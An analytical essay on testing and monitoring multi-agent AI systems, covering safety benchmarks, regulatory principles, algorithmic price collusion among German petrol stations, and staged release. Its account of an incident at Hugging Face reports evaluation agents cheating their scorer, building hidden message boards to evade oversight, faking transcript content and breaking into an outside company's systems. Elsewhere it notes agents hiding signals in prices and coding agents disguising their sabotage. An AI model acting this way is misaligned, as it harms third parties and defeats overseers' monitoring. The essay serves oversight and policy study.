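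*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a 2026 review, covers 40 benchmarks published up to March of that year. Nine focus mainly on multi-agent risks, the largest number for any of the review's ten kinds of risk. But all nine run in closed test environments and give agents only a fixed set of tools, and only two had passed peer review. None tests how one agent's failure spreads to others in a real deployment.

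At least five of the nine are about attacks or deliberate wrongdoing. In PsySafe, for instance, testers give some agents "dark" personality traits and see whether the others follow their lead. In BAD-ACTS, a compromised agent tries to manipulate other agents into harmful acts. These are real dangers, but they differ from harm among agents that all serve their principals faithfully.

MAGPIE comes closer, because nobody attacks the group. Its agents have to share some information to finish a task while keeping the rest private. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information even when its instructions explicitly forbade this. But an agent that ignores such an instruction isn't faithful, so MAGPIE mostly measures a failure of individual agents that appears when they interact.

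Two others deal with collusion directly. ColludeBench checks whether auditors can detect secret collusion, including between two sellers in a pricing game. The customers' surplus in that benchmark fell from 79.3 to zero when agents colluded. In Colosseum, agents that were supposed to cooperate with everyone could form a hidden coalition instead. Colosseum found that detecting this reliably required measuring how far the outcome fell short of the best one available, as well as having a language model read the transcripts. This is a good argument for scoring outcomes as well as conduct.

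GovSim, GT-HarmBench and Vending-Bench Arena are not among the 40, so a count of safety benchmarks leaves out some of the most relevant tests. Developers who look only for "agent safety benchmarks" might miss them too.

Adding one multi-agent benchmark to a system card wouldn't provide much evidence about multi-agent safety either. The review compared twelve models on four benchmarks, none of them multi-agent, to see whether the same models ranked safest each time. On a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (perfect agreement), the result was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. If rankings from single-agent tests differ this much, there is little reason to expect one score from a fishing game to predict behavior in pricing.

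### What public bodies ask for

The most specific official text on multi-agent testing is in the Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Some work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI, but they took part as individuals. The Consensus sets out research priorities and isn't binding. A companion report on agents lists ten principles, the sixth of which is "multi-agent stability", meaning resilience against failures that come from interaction between agents, "which single-agent risk mitigations cannot fully capture".

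The companion report divides the work as follows:

- **Agent developers** set rules for how agents delegate and share context, and work out how errors could spread.
- **Deployers** test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, "even if agents have been individually evaluated as safe for deployment".
- **Everyone shares responsibility** for "testing across deployments that share models, tools, or infrastructure".

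Under this principle, the companies that build the underlying models have no separate task, though under the fifth, which covers attacks, they are supposed to test their models before release. The difference may matter less than it seems, since a company like Anthropic develops both models and agents. But the main duty to test interactions falls on deployers, and a shop that deploys one pricing agent can't easily test it against its competitors' agents. The remaining duty is shared, and no one is named as responsible for it. Each company would benefit if someone ran the tests but would save money by leaving them to others, which is itself a social dilemma.

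The word "stability" also fits some harms better than others. The companion report defines the failures as coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades. Four sellers that charge the monopoly price for a year without a price war show none of these. A deployer could follow the principle carefully and still miss this harm, although Casper and Mindermann mention collusion when they discuss the work of Hammond and colleagues.

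According to Casper and Mindermann, other authorities have begun to recognise the problem in general terms. The US standards agency NIST treats multi-agent threats as a separate area of risk in its consultation on agent security. A Chinese standards committee includes overloaded resources and conflicts that end in deadlock in its list of threats, which resemble the crowded job queue and the coding agents' dispute. Singapore warns in its framework that coordination among agents can have unpredictable effects.

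In its answer to the US consultation, OpenAI wrote that incidents might result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls" rather than from one broken component. If so, the risk is much easier to recognise than to test for, because the number of combinations grows very quickly.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of a whole society, commit to keep assessing and reducing that risk after release. Those assessments could cover harm that appears only when a model interacts with other firms' agents, though by then people are already using the model.

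The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also contributed to Anthropic's card for Opus 5 by assessing the model's hacking skills and alignment. Those are tests of one model, but agents in such tests can interact without the testers intending it. Anderson recounts that copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across the institute's separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents built a hidden message board out of filenames in an internal system. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

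Anyone who scores agents separately has to check that they worked independently. If ten runs share a message board and all ten succeed, one agent may have found the solution and the other nine copied it.

### Why developers rarely run these tests

Safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic harm that testers can trace to one model. Under Anthropic's framework, risk assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models", and the thresholds cover dangers such as help with biological weapons, not small financial harms such as a 64-cent overcharge on a drink.

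That explains the frameworks but not the system cards, which already cover much more than catastrophic harm. The Opus 5 card has sections on political bias, election information and users' mental health, and it could just as well cover effects on prices and access to shared services. Groups of agents can also cause severe harm, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. Anderson argues that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a shared setting, others are likely to follow, and he thinks Anthropic underestimates this risk. But in Anthropic's tests, coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that had processed the same amount of text. A single-agent test may therefore be a fair guide to what a group can do when the work divides neatly, though it is a worse guide to what the group will choose to do.

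Another reason is that no developer controls the other agents in a market. OpenAI can't decide how Google trains Gemini or what a shopkeeper writes in a prompt, and a test with today's rivals may be out of date within months. Casper and Mindermann add that commercial sensitivities can make it hard for companies to test their proprietary agents together.

Developers don't need permission to test their own model against copies of itself, and copies may often meet after release. If each of four sellers in a market independently has a 40% chance of choosing a certain developer's model, there is a 52% chance that at least two of them use it. The chance that all four use it is only 2.6%, so the developer also needs to test mixed groups. It can include rivals' released models in these groups, as Andon Labs does. Unreleased models are harder to include, but OpenAI and Anthropic have carried out a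 joint evaluation exercise using Petri, a tool in which one AI system builds test scenarios for another. The exercise shows that competitors can cooperate on testing, though it didn't involve a market of agents.

Competition law gives developers another reason to leave testing for collusion to others. Price-fixing is already illegal, so the business that uses the agent has good reason to prevent it.

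However, the law usually permits tacit collusion, and competition law has little to do with a flooded job queue or a conflict between coding agents. Even for cartels, punishment comes after customers have paid. A shopkeeper who could be prosecuted for an agent's email needs to know beforehand whether the agent tends to send such emails. Most shopkeepers can't find that out for themselves, so the law makes the developer's test results more valuable.

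Developers can also point out that many of the relevant tendencies show up when one agent faces a scripted rival or colleague. These tests are inexpensive to run, easy to repeat, and show clearly which model is at fault. I think this is the best of the four reasons.

Scripts aren't enough when the result depends on how several agents respond to each other, as it does with price matching. A script also can't show a problem its author didn't think of. Few people would have written a script in which agents flood a job queue, because nobody knew agents would do this until a group of them did.

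Cost is a weaker reason to skip multi-agent tests than it may appear. TechFeed reports that one agent's simulated year in the single-player vending test uses 60 to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies price AI use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If each agent in the Arena uses as many tokens as one playing alone, 26 three-agent games would cost between about $37,000 and $312,000. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range, since agents usually read far more than they write.

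That is a lot for a university group but very little for a large developer. Anthropic reported that about 1,000 agents worked together for up to 30 hours to convert a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. A company that can run a demonstration of that size can also afford to run 26 small markets.

### Who else could run the tests

Developers have the earliest access to a model and are the only ones who can retrain it. But they are also judging their own product, and can choose the scenarios and scoring methods. A reasonable minimum would be for each developer to test its model against scripted rivals and in groups of copies, using a few standard settings, and to publish the results whatever they are.

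Public institutes are better placed to mix unreleased models from different companies, because each company could give its model to the institute without showing it to a competitor. The UK institute already tests Anthropic's models before release. To mix models, it would need the same access from several companies at once, but their release dates rarely coincide. A practical compromise would be to test each new model alongside a fixed set of rivals' latest released models.

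Independent companies can move faster. Andon Labs has run the Arena with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Moonshot AI, and found cartels that Anthropic's main audit had apparently not emphasized. But outside testers depend on developers for early access and may hesitate to publish bad news about a customer.

Deployers know their own instructions and tools better than anyone, and a firm that runs a whole team of agents can test them together. Amazon's cloud business, for example, advises customers to measure how agents communicate and how accurately they hand over tasks. Such tests help with miscoordination inside the firm but much less with harm to outsiders, which the firm may not want to find, especially if the harm is high prices for its customers.

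Online marketplace operators may be the best testers for effects on prices and queues. An operator knows the market's real rules, can see which agents sellers use and can change what those agents see. It could run a closed copy of its market with the most popular agents before admitting a new one. But its interests don't always match its customers', because an operator that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when prices are high. A competition authority could require such a test and choose what to score, but it would have to repeat the test whenever many sellers changed their model or instructions.

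## Monitoring deployed agents in place of testing populations in advance

A marketplace operator that has to repeat its tests whenever sellers change their models might prefer to skip the tests and watch the real market. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing records of agents in real use in order to detect harm. The case for using it instead of testing populations in advance goes like this:

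1. Nobody can know the real population before release.
2. Harm between agents shows up in records.
3. Somebody holds the records of both sides.
4. That somebody can stop the harm before it becomes large or permanent.
5. So monitoring can replace tests of invented populations.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold for the same harm.

### What monitoring consists of

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions that shows whose agent it is and which model it runs on. Casper and Mindermann list identifiers as a research priority because they would help people trace what agents do. A restaurant with ten late cancellations could then learn that eight came from the same booking assistant. But if an agent uses another person's account, its actions will be labeled as that person's.

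Logs record what agents send one another and when, and are most useful if someone reads both agents' logs together. Anderson points out that every monitoring scheme he knows of examines agents one at a time, which fails when somebody splits a harmful task among several agents. Pierucci and colleagues add that agents could hide signals in their prices or in the timing of their actions, where a person reading their messages wouldn't look.

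A statistical screen looks for suspicious patterns in prices, sales or other outcomes. An outsider can run one because it doesn't require access to anyone's messages.

Incident reports come from people who notice that something went wrong. The gym member whose booking disappeared had an obvious reason to complain, but the people with weaker agents in Project Deal rated their deals as fair, so they would have seen nothing to report.

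Finally, someone needs the power to halt agents, for example by suspending an account or pausing all trading, since the other four tools only produce information.

### A screen for cartels

Suppose two towns each have two shops that sell the same kettle. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of each shop's weekly prices as a percentage of its average price.

| Shop | Prices in weeks 1 to 8 (£) | Average | Variation |
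|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown A | 20, 20, 19, 20, 20, 19, 20, 20 | 19.75 | 2.2% |
| Northtown B | 20, 20, 19, 20, 20, 19, 20, 20 | 19.75 | 2.2% |
| Southtown C | 18, 17, 19, 16, 17, 20, 19, 18 | 18.00 | 6.8% |
| Southtown D | 19, 19, 17, 18, 16, 18, 18, 19 | 18.00 | 5.6% |

In weeks 3 and 6, shop A cut its price on Monday morning and shop B matched it by noon. In Southtown, the shops made six cuts between them, and neither ever matched the other's price.

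Northtown looks more like a cartel. Members of a cartel have a reason to keep prices steady, because the others might see any change as cheating. Sellers also have no reason to cut prices when rivals quickly match the cuts, as with the two shops that sold at £10.

There may also be an innocent explanation. Perhaps the Northtown shops buy kettles on a yearly contract at £18.50, while the wholesale price in Southtown changes every week. Shop B may match cuts to avoid losing customers. We can't tell from the table alone, because it leaves out the shops' costs.

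Colluding agents could also evade the screen. If shop A added random changes with a standard deviation of £1 to its prices, its variation would rise to about 5.5%, much like shop D's, but customers would still pay the same on average.

When collusion is rare, even a fairly good screen flags mostly markets without it. Suppose shops collude in 50 of 1,000 towns, and the screen flags 80% of those towns and 10% of the others. It flags 40 towns with collusion and 95 without, so only about 30% of the flagged towns have collusion. The results are a reasonable guide to where to investigate, but a poor basis for fines.

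A sudden change in prices is more informative than a single set of prices. If Northtown's prices had moved like Southtown's until both shops installed pricing agents, and then diverged, the agents would be a much more likely cause.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for changes of this kind at petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Their data were unusually good because German stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time. But nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, and firms rarely disclose their pricing technology (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*). The researchers therefore had to infer from the prices which stations used it.

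Two of them describe the method in a separate article, Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*:

1. For each station, they measured how many times a day it changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather.
2. For each of these four habits, they found the week with the sharpest change.
3. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two habits came within four weeks of each other.

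About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the software's arrival.

Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers relied on differences in adoption between brands. If many of a brand's stations adopted the software, its headquarters had probably helped pay for it, and that help has little to do with how good any one manager is.

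Adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost, by about 15% on average. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase, so better demand prediction alone doesn't explain the higher margins. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and the increase was almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

The size of the margin increase is less certain than the pattern. In an early working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 28%. In a later draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimated 38%. They used three habits instead of four to identify adopters, and counted about 30% of stations as adopters. In both versions, margins didn't change when only one of the two stations adopted.

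The 2021 draft also reports that when both stations had adopted, each was more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This is the same fast matching as in Northtown. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

These findings took years to establish. According to the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The first version of the study reporting the effect, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), appeared about three years after the software, and the journal article appeared about seven years after it.

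Meanwhile, drivers kept paying. If harm continues at a steady rate h, the loss before a halt is

L = h × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt).

In the 2021 draft, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre where both stations adopted. If each station sold 3 million litres a year, h would be €192,000 a year for the pair. If the first evidence were published two years after margins began to rise, the delay would cost their customers €384,000, not counting the time needed to decide on a response.

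Deciding would also have been hard, because tacit collusion is usually legal. A remedy can also backfire. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) studied a petrol market where competition weakened after an antitrust settlement cut one firm off from detailed data on its rivals' prices. They attribute this to the firm in effect committing to its own prices because it couldn't see its rivals'. Hiding past prices from one agent strengthened competition in the laboratory market of Keppo and colleagues, so a regulator couldn't have relied on that experiment.

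The reporting system may even have helped the sellers. It lets drivers find the cheapest station, but Clark and Ershov point out that it also gives pricing software data to learn from and a perfect view of competitors. An authority could collect prices immediately and publish them later, but drivers could then no longer use them to find the cheapest station.

### Which harms monitoring can catch in time

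The German results support the premise that nobody can know the population in advance. The effect on margins depends on whether the station across the road buys similar software, which a developer can't predict. But a test doesn't have to reproduce the real population to show, for example, that an agent often proposes cartels.

Monitoring has a similar weakness, because the population may have changed since the records were collected. It also needs a comparison. The researchers could measure the software's effect on prices because many stations hadn't adopted it. Once every station has, it is hard to tell what prices would have been without it.

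Some harms are much easier to see in records than others. An operator that receives 2.4 million requests and accepts 117 jobs can hardly miss the problem. Prices are also easy to record, but the harm is the gap between the actual price and the competitive one, and records don't contain the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues say pricing agents based on language models are too new to have produced large-scale public data. When a weak bargaining agent costs its user $2.50, the record looks like an ordinary sale, and the loss becomes visible only when someone sorts thousands of sales by model. When agents escalate a conflict, records can point to the wrong culprit, as when Anthropic's coding agents disguised their own code as a rival's.

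The third premise is easiest to satisfy when agents meet on one server, exchange or marketplace, because the owner can see everything that happens there. It is also fairly easy to satisfy for explicit cartels, since one seller's inbox contains both sides of the conversation. Tacit collusion is harder to detect because each seller's records show only its own reasoning and costs.

A software supplier may hold more records. Harrington (2024) reports that many German fuel stations adopted software from the same outside developer, a2i Systems. A supplier that serves competing stations could compare their records. But Clark and Ershov warn that a supplier that pools its customers' data could also coordinate their prices, and few suppliers would be eager to report that their own product harms drivers.

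Whether somebody can stop the harm in time depends on how fast it grows. In the lake where five agents each take 12 tons of fish a month, 40 tons are left at the start of month three. If an inspector closes the lake for that month, the stock grows to 80 tons. The agents can then catch 30 tons in month four and 50 a month from then on. They catch 150 tons over the first four months, compared with 200 if they had limited their catch from the start. If the inspector's figures arrive one month later, the agents will already have emptied the lake.

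| Harm | Who can see it | What a halt can still save | Is monitoring enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded job queue | The operator, within minutes | Nearly everything | Usually |
| Weak bargaining agents | A marketplace that records models | Later deals | Usually, since each loss is small |
| Cartel formed by email | Either seller or its AI provider | Later customers' money | Only if someone reads the emails early |
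| Tacit collusion | Anyone with a long record of prices | Later customers' money, if the law allows a halt | Rarely |
| Overfished lake | Whoever adds up the catches | The lake, until it collapses | Only if the figures arrive in time |
| Sabotage between coding agents | The server's owner | Work with backups | Only with an automatic halt |
| Crash in a financial market | The exchange, within seconds | Later trades | Only with an automatic halt |

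Military escalation isn't in the table because if an agent's advice led to a nuclear strike, the government would learn this from its records too late to prevent the strike.

### The Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI met most of the conditions that the argument for monitoring depends on. It ran all the agents, kept their records and could switch them off.

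The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. While looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave notes for one another in a shared internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the program they thought would score them.

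Anderson writes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled its monitoring systems for these tests. OpenAI's technical report describes something narrower. The company had turned off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their best. Other alarms were still on:

- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in an earlier run of the same test and found that they were using an improvised message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop.
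- **5 July:** After the agents' traffic had crashed the shared service, another alert went off. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing two days later.
- **8 July:** Agents in the new tests started another message board.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 and 20 July:** A further alert led OpenAI to connect its tests with the attack and stop them.

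The halt came 23 days after the first of these alerts. Staff had seen the message board on the first day, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise what it meant.

OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues didn't check it. Under the new rules, staff should hear of a serious warning within 30 minutes and pause the work if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An hour would have been fast enough for this attack, which took days to develop, but it is too slow for a market that can collapse in minutes.

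Reading the records afterwards was also difficult. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credit in six days. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The agents under investigation had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The model that did the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family.

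These agents are not a clear example of individually aligned agents causing harm together. Their instructions allowed only one method of solving each task, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents also all had the same principal. The message board made the harm much worse, because agents shared their findings and joined in to help their peers, but each agent that joined was already breaking its instructions.

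That should have made the incident easier to detect than many collective harms, because there were many broken rules for a monitor to flag. A monitor that checks only for broken rules would flag nothing at two petrol stations whose software lawfully matches each other's price cuts.

The attack also began in a pre-release test, so a developer that tests groups of capable agents has to monitor the tests too.

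### Privacy, secrecy and missing access

The records of the agents and the break-in were split between OpenAI and Hugging Face respectively. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not compare stolen login details until 20 July, when they realised that they might be investigating the same incident. Agent identifiers might have saved some of that time, but probably not much, because the agents had used other people's credentials.

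Companies have good reasons not to share records freely, because logs of exchanges contain whatever people tell their agents, such as how much they can afford. In the simulated office, a full log would have revealed that Alice and Carol had accused Bob of harassment. Such a log might help an investigator find out why a job went unfilled, but it could do serious harm if their manager read it.

Secrecy between competitors also protects customers, because sellers who could see each other's costs and agents' instructions would find it easier to collude. But an investigator needs those costs, and perhaps the instructions, to show that two sellers charge more than the competitive price. A competition authority is therefore a better place to combine such records than a trade association or a shared software supplier.

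Firms could also keep their own logs and hand them over only when a screen flags their market. That protects privacy better, but firms have to keep the logs long enough. In Germany, margins took about a year to rise, so a firm that deleted its logs after 90 days would have no record of when the software was learning.

When someone runs an openly available model on a private computer, no AI provider can keep a log. Where there is a provider, outsiders may depend on its cooperation to see the records. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues in and gave them a great deal of data, but it could remove non-public information from their report, and they had no access to the main model involved. They say that, apart from the removals they mention, none affected anything important to their conclusions. Two rival sellers under suspicion would have much less reason to cooperate than OpenAI did.

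### Staged release

Testing and monitoring can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets as a complement to later investigations. They would flag an algorithm that punishes price cuts in order to keep prices high. Casper and Mindermann recommend real-world trials with a gradual rollout, as in medicine, to study how AI affects users' mental health. A similar scheme for pricing agents could work like this:

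1. The developer tests the agent against scripted rivals and in mixed groups, and fixes any serious misconduct.
2. The developer and a marketplace operator choose what to measure and how bad a result would stop the release.
3. The operator admits the agent to a few randomly chosen markets and keeps similar markets without it for comparison.
4. If the results stay within the limit, the operator admits the agent to more markets. If they don't, it withdraws the agent.

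This gives monitoring the comparison group that it usually lacks. But whether the trial detects a harm can depend on who gets the agent first. Suppose there are 1,000 markets with two sellers each. If the operator admits the agent for a random 10% of sellers, both sellers will have it in only about 10 markets. If the harm appears only when both adopt, as in Germany, the trial will probably miss it. If the operator instead offers the agent to both sellers in 100 markets and all of them accept, the same number of sellers will have it, but the harm could appear in ten times as many markets.

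The customers in those 100 markets bear the risk, so the operator should be ready to refund them if prices rise. Each stage also has to last long enough for harm to appear. A three-month trial of the German software would probably have found no effect, because margins took about a year to rise. But a year's delay is a substantial loss if the agent turns out to be harmless and useful, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Since cartel-forming has appeared and disappeared between versions of the same company's models, a new version should go back at least to the first step.

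Outside a marketplace, it is less clear who could run such a scheme. A developer can limit how many customers get its agent, but it can't make two competing firms adopt the agent together. Reid and colleagues recommend staged rollout for agents that one organisation controls, and they note that agents from different organisations may have no coordinated oversight. For those populations, a regulator or industry body would have to decide where to start the rollout and when to stop it.

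Staged release works only for harms that are small at a small scale and can be stopped by halting the deployment. Overcharging in a few towns or crowding on one server meets both conditions. A military crisis doesn't, because the first real case could be the disaster. Evidence about that risk has to come from simulations, even if they are imperfect.
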